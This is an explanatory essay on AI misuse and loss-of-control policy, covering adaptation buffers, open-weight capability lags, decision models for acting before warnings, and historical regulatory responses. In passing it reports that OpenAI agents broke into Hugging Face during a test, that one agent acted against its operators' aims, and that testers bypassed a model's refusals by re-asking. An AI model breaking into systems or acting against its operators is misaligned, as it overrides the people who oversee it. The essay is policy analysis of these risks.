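Toner distinguishes between two targets for policy. A *frontier target* is whatever the best models can do at a given time, and reaching it costs more every year. A *fixed-capability target* is a particular ability, such as helping a novice hack the US power grid, and the cost of reproducing it falls quickly after the first model achieves it. She says a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less uranium every year, until the traces in the soil of a large plot of land were enough and the authorities had to watch anyone who owned one.

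Toner calls the time between the first demonstration of a capability and its wide availability an adaptation buffer. During this period, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. Developers can lengthen the buffer by keeping new capabilities private for months or years. Researchers can also lengthen it by forecasting a capability before any model has it, for example by testing how much current models help people with steps towards a biological weapon.

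Toner limits her argument to misuse. It doesn't apply to the most advanced models, and she thinks export controls on chips could help reduce the number of countries and companies able to train them. It also doesn't cover AI systems that escape human control. She is much less confident that adaptation would help there because, she writes, people have long experience of powerful tools falling into the wrong hands but none of machines more capable than themselves.

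### How long the buffer is in 2026

The lag between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones roughly measures the buffer, because an open-weight release makes a capability permanently available to anyone. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates this lag with an index that combines many tests of general capability. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), measures the lag for hacking, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a newer figure for cyber capabilities.

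| Estimate | What it measures | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, earlier estimate | General capability | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| AISI, models of January to September 2025 | Cyber | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. On short tasks that each require a particular hacking skill, the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. On simulated attacks against whole networks, it only matched Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before GLM-5.2. One of these simulations has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI treats the simulations as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

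It is unclear whether the buffer is shrinking, because AISI found a shorter lag than in 2025, while Epoch's general measure grew slightly, and the two use different tests. The true gap could also be wider than tests suggest. *How far behind are open models?* finds that public benchmarks understate it by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. AISI cautions that its result doesn't predict how soon open-weight models will match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models whose hacking ability jumped in April 2026. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, an open-weight model stronger than GLM-5.2, was far behind the leading US models at exploiting software flaws.

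When open-weight models do catch up, attackers may also pay less to use them. AISI paid about $85 for one long attack simulation with either Claude model. It estimates $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, though DeepSeek's model didn't get as far. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task, but the testers got round this by asking again.

A developer can lengthen the buffer by withholding a model. According to the journalist Derek Thompson (2026), Anthropic said in April 2026 that Mythos was too dangerous to release to the public. Defenders benefit from the delay only if they get access to the model in the meantime, and the buffer would end at once if someone stole the weights.

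### What defenders can finish in that time

Four to seven months should be enough for a software company to search its own code with a frontier model, fix the flaws it finds and release an update. Its customers then have to install the update, which is harder for a hospital or a small water utility that can't easily switch off its equipment. Toner suggests training infrastructure operators to deal with AI-driven attacks and helping them change their security practices, but she accepts that this could be extremely difficult. A government could start such a programme within the buffer but probably wouldn't finish it.

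Toner's proposals for biology also vary in how long they would take. An agency could buy protective equipment or tighten the screening of DNA orders fairly quickly if it already had the money and legal powers. A universal flu vaccine or a drug that works against many viruses would take years of research and trials. Toner says she isn't an expert in either field and means her lists only as a sketch.

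The hypothetical regulator in the first section needed 28 months to put a measure into effect, which is four to seven times as long as one of these buffers. Slow projects are still worthwhile, because a backup generator protects a hospital against next year's models as well as this year's. But somebody has to start them before the capability appears, which is why forecasts are so useful. When Toner wrote, she thought the buffer had already begun for AI that helps novices make known pathogens, because OpenAI had reported that its models were close to giving meaningful help.

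She doesn't promise that this will be enough. If several new kinds of misuse arrive within a few years, together with economic upheaval and AI systems that people might lose control of, she is pessimistic about humanity's chances.

### The case for AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are more hopeful. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that AI will change the world as electricity did, over decades and under human control. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products and adopting those products. Methods can improve suddenly, but people and organisations still have to change how they work.

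Factories took nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station to get large productivity gains from electricity, because owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor see signs of the same slowness with AI. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Adoption is even slower where mistakes are dangerous. One company's tool for predicting sepsis seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

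Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the main defences against misuse have to lie outside the model. A model that helps write a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish marketing from fraud. Email filters and secure browsers work against both human- and AI-written fraud, and defenders can use AI themselves, as Google does to find flaws in open-source software.

They call this approach resilience and contrast it with nonproliferation, which limits who can have powerful AI. Nonproliferation relies on a few barriers that a leak or a cheaper training method could break. It could also leave much of the economy dependent on a few models with the same weaknesses, so an attack could spread widely, as computer worms once did because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows.

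### Thompson's objection

Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, calls their essay one of the best he has seen about AI. He agrees that it fits much of the economic evidence, since growth is average, US unemployment is below 5%, and employment and wages are rising even for radiologists, whose jobs seemed vulnerable.

Thompson then considers the opposing view, that recursive self-improvement could soon give AI abilities that strain laws and systems of government. Cars changed the world, he writes, but they "did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses." He cites Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who puts the chance of such self-improvement by 2028 at 60%. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts it within 2 to 10 years, and argues that it would produce models that overturn Narayanan and Kapoor's assumptions about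 what AI cannot do.

In a reply on the Knight First Amendment Institute's website, Kapoor and Narayanan report that Thompson also points to cyberattacks, biological weapons, and abilities that surprise even a model's developers. They say he concludes that AI is abnormal enough to justify extraordinary government action, including bans on selling products that are too dangerous. They add that he leaves the details of such restrictions vague.

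Their reply concedes that an attacker can cause harm without going through the slow process of organisational adoption. A criminal needs only one working model, so the 40 years that factories took to adapt to electricity are no reason to worry less about misuse. The risk of misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new ability. In their reply, they also expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk, and they don't expect a smooth transition by default. They call the US government's record on resilience underwhelming, and their original essay noted the long-standing argument that governments massively underinvest in areas such as pandemic prevention. A later section covers the political reasons for this.

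Kapoor and Narayanan still prefer resilience, because they expect restrictions to grow harsher while achieving less. To keep advanced AI from attackers, a government would have to control open-weight models and perhaps paid access to closed ones, with officials approving each release. Nuclear nonproliferation was at least somewhat enforceable because weapons need enriched uranium, and AI has no such bottleneck. They also recall that the US government once restricted exports of encryption software to keep it from criminals. The government later dropped these controls, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

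Kapoor and Narayanan accept some limits. They think voluntary pre-release tests could give defenders more time, and they regard export controls on chips as a modest measure. This puts them close to Toner, who wants short delays and a great effort to use them well. They disagree with Thompson mostly about lasting restrictions. But a few months' delay helps little if nobody builds the defences, so the weak record they admit is a problem for their proposal as well as his.

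### Many small attacks

Adaptation works best against fraud, ordinary hacking and other misuse that consists of many small attempts. Defenders see frequent examples and can learn from them. A measure that stops 80% of attempts removes most of the harm, and victims can usually recover from the rest. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that software tools have for years found security flaws at a scale no human could match. Anyone could download these tools, but they came to be used mainly for defence, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems. The transition was painful, and for a while teenagers could bring down major shopping sites and search engines.

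AI doesn't automatically give all defenders the same advantage. A company with a large security team can use frontier models immediately, while a school may not know which of its machines need an update. Attackers can look for the weakest target, so average defences can improve while the worst-protected institutions suffer more.

### A single biological attack

When one successful attack can kill millions, the important figure is the chance that at least one succeeds. In the invented example, 14% of planned attacks got past both avoidance and defence. If ten groups each planned to release a dangerous pathogen, and each independently had a 14% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 78%. To keep the chance of any success below 1% across 1,000 planned attacks, each attack could have only about a 1 in 100,000 chance.

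Biological weapons are much harder to make than fraudulent emails. Kapoor and Narayanan note that an attacker needs materials, specialised equipment and practical skills that are hard to learn from text. Governments can act at these points by screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials. They can also ask trusted experts to attempt the process with AI's help and look for gaps. These measures would also work against terrorists who don't use AI.

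Most deaths in a pandemic would come after the first infections, so remedy can still save many lives. Masks, vaccines and early detection would slow the spread, but only if governments had prepared them in advance. Temporarily restricting the relevant AI capabilities is therefore more useful against pandemics than against fraud, provided governments use the time to prepare. How much time they have is unclear, since AISI warns against applying its cyber results to other capabilities.

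### Loss of control

The adaptation buffer protects people least against AI that acts on its own. The buffer exists because a capability usually appears in a few closely held models before it spreads. If the most advanced model is itself the threat, the danger can begin as soon as its developer creates it, before the capability spreads. Any time to adapt would then have to come from forecasts or from warning signs in weaker models.

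Narayanan and Kapoor consider this kind of catastrophe speculative, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could help establish whether it is. They argue that organisations give a system important decisions only after it has proved reliable in less important ones, and would quickly stop using a robot that broke traffic laws to fetch paperclips faster. They regard deception by AI as an engineering problem, and expect better AI to help detect it.

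This is a reasonable account of how a bank or hospital adopts software, but it doesn't cover everything that can go wrong inside a laboratory. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, before any customer had decided to trust them. Better security at the target might have stopped them, so Narayanan and Kapoor are right that defences against human hackers also help against misaligned AI. Those defences become less reliable as the AI gets better than the defenders at finding ways through, and people can't remedy the harm if they have permanently lost the power to correct the AI.

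Some resilience measures could make matters worse. Narayanan and Kapoor favour open-weight releases because they spread defensive tools and prevent a few companies from controlling AI, but they acknowledge that such releases could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They advise governments to proceed cautiously and be ready to change course. A government that changed course could stop later releases but could not recall models already published.

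## Models of acting now, waiting for warnings, or committing in advance

A government that isn't sure how dangerous advanced AI is can restrict it now, wait for a warning, or decide in advance what it will do if a particular warning comes. Economists have modelled when to act early and when to wait. Lawyers and AI policy researchers have proposed ways to decide in advance.

### A race between warning, response and catastrophe

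An invented model shows what the choice depends on. In it, AI will cause a catastrophe unless society protects itself. Warnings arrive at an average rate of w a year and catastrophe at a rate of c a year. After a warning, society begins a response, which it completes at a rate of r a year, so r = 1/3 means that a response takes three years on average.

If two events occur at random and their rates are constant, the chance that one comes first is its own rate divided by the sum of both. The warning therefore comes before the catastrophe with probability w/(w + c). The response then finishes before the catastrophe with probability r/(r + c). Multiplying these gives q, the chance that society is protected in time:

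q = w/(w + c) × r/(r + c)

Suppose there is one warning a year and a response takes three years. If catastrophe would take 20 years on average (c = 0.05), q is about 0.83. If it would take two years (c = 0.5), q is about 0.27, even though society is just as alert and responds just as quickly. Two people could therefore agree about how governments behave and still disagree about whether to wait for warnings, because one expects AI to become dangerous sooner.

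In the faster world, doubling the number of warnings would raise q from 0.27 to 0.32, while halving the response time would raise it to 0.38. Halving the response time helps more because the response is the slower step.

### When acting now is worth its cost

A real government doesn't know whether the world is dangerous. Let p be the probability that it is, L the loss from a catastrophe, C the cost of a protective measure, and e the share of the risk that the measure removes. A government that acts now pays C even if the world turns out to be safe.

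Waiting means acting only after a warning. If there are no false alarms, a government that waits in a safe world never pays. In a dangerous world, it gets the measure in place in time with probability q, and the model assumes that it pays only then. The expected costs are:

Act now: C + p(1 − e)L

Wait: pL − pqeL + pqC

Acting now is better when its total is lower. Subtracting pL from both totals and collecting the terms with C gives C(1 − pq) < p(1 − q)eL, or:

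C < p(1 − q)eL / (1 − pq)

The numerator is the protection society loses by waiting, and the denominator is the chance that waiting saves the cost of the measure.

With p = 0.2, e = 0.5 and L = 100, acting now is better than waiting if the measure costs less than about 2.1 in the slower world or 7.7 in the faster one. If the government had to choose between acting now and never acting, it should pay up to peL, which is 10 in both worlds, so a measure that costs 5 would be worth taking in either. But when waiting is also an option, that measure is worth taking now only in the faster world. Acting now has an expected total cost of 15 in both worlds, while waiting has an expected total cost of 12.5 in the slower world and 17.6 in the faster one.

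The formula favours early action because it assumes that a measure adopted today works immediately. If the measure also takes three years on average, and the government pays on completion, the thresholds fall to about 0.5 and 1.6. Acting early then saves only the time spent waiting for a warning, so it matters most when warnings are rare.

False alarms make waiting less attractive. If a safe world has a 25% chance of producing a false alarm, and the government responds with the same measure, the original thresholds rise from 2.1 and 7.7 to 2.7 and 9.8, because waiting saves money less often. In both worlds, fewer than half of first warnings would then be genuine. Officials who know this may stop responding to warnings, which would lower q.

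The danger may also grow while the government waits. If c is 0.05 until the first warning and 0.5 afterwards, q is 0.38 and the threshold is 6.7. A government that assumed c would stay at 0.05 would set the threshold at 2.1 and put off many measures that it should take immediately.

### Option value

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and independently Claude Henry, analysed irreversible decisions made before all the facts are known. Suppose a planner can flood a valley for a dam. The dam is equally likely to be worth 60 more than the valley or 40 less, so building it now has an expected value of 10. If the planner can find out which is true first and build only if the dam is worth more, the expected value rises to 30. The difference of 20 is the option value of leaving the valley alone for now, ignoring any loss from delay, and it exists even if the planner doesn't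 dislike risk.

This argument supports restricting AI first, since nobody can restore lost lives or recall published model weights. But Winter and Bullock (2026) warn in *Radical Optionality* that regulation also tends to be much harder to undo than people expect. They cite the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, a US law on home taping that personal computers soon made mostly obsolete. They also argue that excessive rules on nuclear power probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths from air pollution, so restrictions can cause irreversible harm too.

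A legislature can repeal a bad law, even if slowly, but extinction is irreversible. Winter and Bullock reply that AI might prevent a catastrophe, such as a pandemic or nuclear war, and that research would continue in authoritarian states if democracies stopped. The option value of a restriction therefore depends on whether it actually prevents the dangerous choice.

In a climate exercise in *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026), a planner can cut emissions now or wait for better evidence on how strongly they affect the climate. Waiting is worth more when the evidence would remove more uncertainty, but a large enough penalty for irreversible damage makes it better to act now. Waiting can be best if people learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, while slow learning and a risk of sudden change favour early action.

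### Slow adoption as a way to learn

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) studies how fast an economy should adopt a technology that might turn out to be disastrous. Each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one, such as generative AI, whose productivity grows faster. If a disaster happens, sectors that use the new technology suffer damage in proportion to its productivity, and some of them can't switch back.

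Society learns about the danger by waiting. Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that none will come, and the speed of learning doesn't depend on how many sectors have adopted the technology. A sector should switch when its yearly gain is larger than its expected loss, which is the product of four quantities:

chance that the technology is disastrous × yearly rate at which the disaster would strike × chance of being unable to switch back × value of the lasting loss

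The least dangerous sectors therefore switch first, and the others follow as confidence grows.

In their numerical example, Acemoglu and Lensman assume a 20% chance that the technology is disastrous. This is double the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, because they also include less extreme misuse. They assume that the disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average, that half of the sectors using the technology could not switch back, and that the damage would be one to five times a sector's output. Under these assumptions, 20 years without a disaster would lower the chance that the technology is disastrous to about 8%.

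It is then best to take about 40 years to reach full adoption if productivity grows by 2.6% a year with the new technology, compared with 2% with the old one, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8%. A better technology should spread more slowly because its growing power also makes a disaster worse, and because a short delay matters little when the eventual benefits are large.

The size of this effect depends heavily on the discount rate, the yearly rate at which the model reduces the value of future gains and losses. Acemoglu and Lensman set it at 4%. In the most dangerous sector, the net loss each year (damage minus output) is four times the sector's output. At 2.6% growth, the present value of these losses is about 290 times the sector's current output. At 3.8% growth, it is 2,000 times, because growth almost cancels the discounting. Acemoglu and Lensman present the figures as a simple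 example and urge caution in interpreting them. If damage is smaller than the benefits of using the technology, faster growth is a reason to adopt it sooner.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, companies adopt the technology too quickly because they ignore part of the harm to others. A tax could correct this, but it would have to differ between sectors. AI-made disinformation, for example, could harm democracy while being profitable for a social media platform, and a single tax on all sectors would still let that platform adopt early. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest a "regulatory sandbox", which lets low-risk sectors choose freely and bans the technology in high-risk sectors until people know more.

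The model is about adoption, so it fits harms that grow as more businesses use AI. It is less useful for analyzing a dangerous system that escapes from a laboratory before anyone adopts it. If development continued at full speed, slower adoption could give false comfort, since time would pass without a disaster while the technology became more dangerous.

### When learning requires deployment

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) questions the assumption that people learn about harm just by waiting. He calls learning by waiting "lab learning" and contrasts it with learning by doing, in which people discover harm only by using the technology.

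His model has two periods. Using AI throughout the economy gives a benefit b in each period and, with probability µ, causes harm d, which is larger than b. If the technology is harmful, a planner who adopts it in a share x of the economy has a chance x of finding out before the second period. Full adoption therefore always reveals the truth. If the planner can then withdraw the technology, the expected value of full adoption is:

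b − µd + δ(1 − µ)b

Here δ is the weight on the second period. Suppose b = 1, d = 4 and δ = 0.9. Without any learning, the planner should adopt AI only if the chance of harm is below 25%. With learning by doing, it is worth adopting up to about 39%, because the planner accepts an expected loss at first in return for knowing what to do later. (The manuscript states a higher cut-off, but its own payoff expression gives this one.)

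If the planner can't withdraw the technology, caution becomes more valuable. With the same payoffs and a 25% chance of harm, the planner does best by first adopting AI in half the economy, which allows some learning without exposing everyone. The table gives Gans's general results for how learning changes first-period adoption. A planner is optimistic if AI seems worth adopting on current evidence and pessimistic otherwise.

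| How people learn | Adoption can be reversed | Adoption can't be reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By using AI | Adopt faster | Optimists adopt more slowly; pessimists may adopt faster |
| In the laboratory | No change | Optimists adopt more slowly; pessimists don't change |

Gans is mostly concerned with job losses, misinformation and cybersecurity. He points out that laboratory tests may miss how people react to AI over time. A test might show that students cheat with a chatbot, for example, but not whether the chatbot helps them learn over several years.

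Learning by doing can't help prevent extinction unless smaller harms come first. But some of the most worrying behaviour appears in tests that require no public release, including the test that led to the Hugging Face intrusion. Governments can therefore learn different things about AI at different speeds, and they may learn little about loss of control from a rule that delays the use of AI in schools.

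The size of the harm also affects which legal tools are suitable. Gans finds in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* that holding companies liable after harm occurs often works better than restricting technologies beforehand. But liability gives a company little extra reason to be careful once the possible damage exceeds its assets, and no court could collect damages after an existential catastrophe.

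### A catastrophe that is already under way

Most models assume either that a catastrophe has already begun or that society is safe as long as nothing has happened. Liski and Salanié (2026), in *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, allow for uncertainty about which is true. They compare the situation to skating on thin ice, which may crack some time before it breaks. A skater who turns back at the first crack will be closer to the shore when the ice breaks. In their model, however, the planner cannot see the crack and knows only whether the catastrophe has happened.

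They call the probability that past actions have already triggered the catastrophe "the legacy of the past". Suppose one past step had a probability F of triggering it, and the catastrophe follows after a random delay that averages 1/λ years. If nothing has happened t years later, the legacy is:

F × e^(−λt) / (1 − F + F × e^(−λt))

If F is 30% and the average delay is five years, the legacy falls to about 26% after one quiet year, 14% after five and 5% after ten. A short pause therefore provides little reassurance when harm takes years to appear. The legacy is also higher after rapid recent growth than after the same growth long ago.

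A high legacy can justify taking either more risk or less, depending on how much preparation would reduce the damage. If preparation would do little, the planner should take more risk to enjoy the benefits before the catastrophe arrives, which Liski and Salanié call fatalism. If preparation would greatly reduce the damage, the planner should retreat first and may resume later if nothing happens. In one of Liski and Salanié's simulated pandemics, the best policy is a complete lockdown that the government gradually relaxes until infections return to their original level.

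Liski and Salanié apply the model to pandemics and climate change. A similar problem would arise with AI if a company had already released a system's weights and someone was secretly using them to prepare an attack. Stopping further releases wouldn't stop that attack, but better defences could still limit the damage. Fatalism is a poor basis for policy on human extinction, because the policy that makes the most of the time one planner has left may also remove any remaining chance of survival for everyone else.

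### Limits on speed and risk

More recent papers study rules that change as people learn. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) includes both learning by waiting and learning by advancing the technology. Waiting delays the benefits, while advancing is risky because it can't be undone. The paper favours an adaptive limit on how fast companies may advance, and proves that this works whatever a company's preferences and however it learns, which is useful to a regulator who can't observe either.

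The paper also says that the pause many public figures called for in 2023 seems premature in hindsight, since more powerful models had not caused significant harm and had taught people a great deal. The paper appeared in June 2026, a month before the Hugging Face intrusion. A lack of significant harm would be expected early on even in a dangerous world, so it is only limited evidence that waiting was safe.

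*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares two rules for developing a system when it is uncertain how productive safety research will be. A risk ceiling fixes the acceptable risk and lets the completion date vary, while a deadline fixes the date and accepts whatever risk remains. If safety research goes badly, customers wait longer under a ceiling and are exposed to a more dangerous system under a deadline. The paper also considers a pause that becomes more valuable later, when researchers may be able to learn more from each month of work.

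It cites a 2026 paper by Trammell and Aschenbrenner that separates risk that accumulates with time from risk that accumulates with progress. In the simple model above, a pause lowers c while it lasts if danger comes mainly from taking the next technical step. But if the danger comes from criminals using existing models, c stays high during the pause and governments need defences.

### Deciding before the warning

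Governments can also respond faster to a warning by doing some of the work in advance. Suppose, in the invented model, that a law already specifying what to do after a warning cuts the response time from three years to three months. In the faster world, q rises from 0.27 to 0.59, and the cost below which it is better to act now falls from 7.7 to 4.6. Preparation can't make waiting completely safe, however. Even with an instant response, q would be only 0.67, because one time in three the catastrophe would come before any warning.

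Holden Karnofsky set out one form of this approach in a 2024 paper on "if-then commitments" for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. A company promises to have a specified safeguard in place if a model gains a specified dangerous ability. In an example quoted in Skladany's *Adaptive AI Laws*, if a model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, its developer would have to make sure that ordinary users couldn't easily get such help. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all made such promises.

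Skladany considers them insufficient because they don't cover every company, carry no penalties and let each company judge what is safe enough. He wants legislatures to pass contingent statutes, laws that take effect only under stated conditions. A law could increase unemployment benefits if AI destroyed jobs, or ban AI systems from making their own biological designs in automated laboratories once they passed a certain level of ability. A sliding scale could tighten the rules gradually.

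Such a law lets politicians agree on a response without first agreeing on a forecast. A sceptic who thinks a dangerous ability will never appear can expect the law to impose little burden. But legislators still have to choose a trigger that remains meaningful as technology changes. Winter and Bullock cite SB 1047, a Californian bill vetoed in 2024, which would have covered only models that cost over $100 million to train. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. Changing the threshold would have required a new law, so Winter and Bullock prefer to let an agency update such definitions, with oversight from elected officials.

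They also want governments to build the capacity to respond before deciding which restrictions they need, because hiring experts and setting up secure testing takes years. Their proposals include reporting requirements, audits and protection for whistleblowers, which they expect to cost companies little. In the model, these measures would raise w, because officials would hear of more warnings, and r, because officials would be ready to act on them. A government may also need such measures to know when a contingent law's trigger has been met.

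### Testing triggers on real incidents

In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) wrote eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response. They tested the criteria on ten incidents, and on variations of those incidents, before anyone had to rely on them. The criteria cover whether AI caused the incident, how severe the harm was, whether it could spread across borders, and whether the event was a near miss. Some dangers, such as the theft of model weights or a developer losing control of a model, trigger escalation before any harm occurs.

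Five incidents met the criteria for escalation, including a state-sponsored cyber-espionage campaign. Two others led only to an alert, which means sharing information or offering support. One of those two involved an autonomous agent acting against its operators' aims, the kind of event that could warn of a later loss of control. The remaining three were discarded: an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, a case in which someone failed to pass on a credible sign of danger, and a military use of AI that fell outside the criteria's scope.

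Many small harms were hard to detect one at a time. xAI's Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual sexual images an hour at the peak, each of which might seem too minor to escalate. Gomez and colleagues detected this case by grouping related incidents, as European financial rules already require for computer failures with a common cause. California's SB 53 has no such provision. One of its triggers requires the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or over $1 billion in property damage, a threshold that many smaller incidents could fail to meet.

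Some harms have no clear beginning, so a trigger that responds to any case would always be on. For example, OpenAI has estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or about 500,000 people, show signs associated with psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Gomez and colleagues suggest setting a normal level and escalating when the rate or severity rises unusually fast, as banks do with fraud losses. This requires companies to agree on what to count.

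The researchers designed both the criteria and the test, and ten chosen incidents can't show how often the triggers would fail in general. Still, the test revealed gaps that were hard to see in the written rules. Legislators could run similar tests on a contingent statute before passing it.

### Whether commitments survive competition

Even a well-designed trigger may fail if acting on it is expensive. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, explains why companies resist precise commitments. A company that moves quickly can gain customers, while the benefits of a safer industry go to everyone. Vague promises also let managers change their minds if a rival gets ahead. Each unnecessary pause after a false alarm gives critics a reason to demand a looser rule.

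Uncertainty about the danger makes cooperation harder. Mengesha cites experiments on climate cooperation in which players could avoid a shared disaster by contributing enough money. When they didn't know how much was enough, contributions collapsed, even though the players understood the stakes and preferred to cooperate. AI companies likewise don't know which capability will be catastrophic.

Some commitments depend explicitly on what competitors do. Mengesha notes that Anthropic's policy allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without such safeguards. This protects a careful company from falling behind, but it also means that one company's carelessness can lead others to weaken their safeguards. Anthropic has since dropped its pledge to pause, an episode covered in a later section.

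Mengesha proposes a public registry in which AI companies, cloud providers and government agencies would file plans for specified emergencies. Each organisation would state what would trigger its response, what it would do and what resources it would commit. The authority running the registry could find gaps, run drills and show organisations how their plans conflict. Mengesha thinks this transparency might improve coordination considerably even without legal force.

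Companies could still be tempted to break a published plan, so the proposal also includes bonds that they would forfeit if they failed to act. Suppose a company would gain $3 billion by continuing during a required pause and believes there is a 50% chance that the authority would enforce the penalty. The bond would have to exceed $6 billion to make stopping the better choice. If the company expected to win a decisive lead over its rivals, the necessary bond could be larger than it could afford.

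A law can reduce this problem by making every company in the country stop at the same time, though foreign competitors could continue. An agreement to pause only if rivals do the same would protect each company from falling behind, but each would need a way to check that the others had stopped work on unreleased models.

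## How societies responded to warnings about earlier technologies

Both sides of the dispute over AI warnings appeal to history. Optimists cite drug laws and reactor safety, which improved after accidents. Pessimists cite Covid-19, which killed millions of people but did not make governments much more interested in prevention. The table compares six cases. A response counts as binding if somebody could enforce it or if governments adopted it as a treaty.

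| Warning | Time to a binding response | What changed | What helped or hindered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elixir Sulfanilamide, a US medicine that killed more than 100 people in 1937 | About 8 months | Companies had to show that a new drug was safe before selling it | Congress already had a bill |
| Reactor accident at Three Mile Island, 1979 | About 14 months to the regulator's action plan; some measures unfinished after 10 years | Operator training, control rooms, inspections and emergency plans | Every plant already needed a licence |
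| Reactor explosion at Chernobyl, 1986 | 5 months | Governments must report accidents that could spread radiation abroad | The treaty cost its members little |
| Evidence in 1974 that common industrial gases destroy ozone | 13 years | Countries cut and later almost ended production | Few producers, and substitutes within reach |
| Covid-19, 2020 | Weeks for relief laws; over 5 years for a pandemic agreement | Large emergency spending, but little prevention | A long crisis, and disputes between governments |
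| Scientists' concern in 1974 about combining DNA from different organisms | About 2 years | Safety rules for publicly funded US laboratories | Few laboratories, and no products yet |

### A poisonous medicine and a stalled bill

In June 1937 a salesman for the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee reported that customers wanted a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug for streptococcal infections that had a good safety record as a tablet and a powder. The company's chief chemist found that it dissolved in diethylene glycol, which causes kidney failure. According to Ballentine's *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (1981), the company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and smell and then sent out 633 shipments. Nobody tested whether it was poisonous, and the law didn't require a test.

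The first shipments left in early September. On 11 October the American Medical Association heard from doctors in Tulsa that patients had died. The association's laboratory identified the poison, and the association warned the public through newspapers and radio. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then sent nearly all of its 239 inspectors and chemists to find the bottles. They and local officials recovered just over 234 of the 240 gallons. The remaining six gallons or so had killed more than 100 people, many of them children.

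The FDA could seize the medicine only because Massengill had mislabelled it. The word "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, which it didn't. Ballentine writes that if Massengill had called it a "solution", the FDA would have had no legal power to recover it.

According to the FDA, a bill to replace the 1906 drug law had been stalled in Congress for five years. The public outcry pushed it through, and President Roosevelt signed it on 25 June 1938. The deaths also led Congress to strengthen the bill by requiring companies to prove a new drug safe before releasing it. *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage* describes how this changed the FDA from an agency that mainly confiscated bad drugs into one that increasingly oversaw the evaluation of new ones.

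Warnings before the elixir had not been enough to pass the bill. Ballentine quotes the FDA's commissioner on the drug dinitrophenol, which had already blinded and killed people, and on another that damaged the liver. The FDA had also put together an exhibit of dangerous products that were legal to sell, which a reporter named the "American Chamber of Horrors".

A similar sequence followed 25 years later. The sedative thalidomide caused thousands of birth defects in other countries, but the 1938 law helped keep it off the American market. Even so, news of the disaster helped another pending drug bill pass Congress in 1962.

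### Two reactor accidents

On 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The control room instruments showed the valve was closed, and no gauge measured the water level around the reactor core. The operators thought the system was filling up and cut back the emergency water supply, so part of the core melted. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission found no detectable health effects, and its *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* estimates that the two million people nearby received, on average, about a sixth of the radiation dose of a chest X-ray.

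This nearly harmless accident changed how the whole industry ran its plants. *The Status of Recommendations of the President's Commission* (NRC, 1989) reports that every operating company had to have a simulator and train its staff to diagnose malfunctions. The NRC made its operator examinations harder to pass, and engineers reviewed and modified control rooms. State and local authorities began holding emergency drills with the plants every two years. The NRC also expanded an existing programme so that at least two of its inspectors worked full-time at each plant.

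Within nine months of the Three Mile Island accident, the nuclear industry set up its own body to police safety, according to *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*, published by NEI, the industry's trade association. Plant owners had a reason to watch one another, since an accident at any plant would have hurt them all. The accident also hastened the launch in 1982 of international teams that review safety at power plants, according to NucNet, a nuclear news service.

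In these accounts, a regulator and an industry describe their own improvement, and they list measures without showing how much each one reduced the risk. The president's commission also made a major recommendation that was not adopted, to replace the NRC's five commissioners with a single administrator. Still, the NRC could require extensive changes without waiting for Congress because no plant could operate without its licence.

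The explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, on 26 April 1986 did far more harm. The Soviet government made no public announcement until 28 April, after a nuclear plant in Sweden had detected the fallout. In September governments adopted a convention that obliges a country to report any nuclear accident that could spread significant radiation across its borders. The convention came into force a month later.

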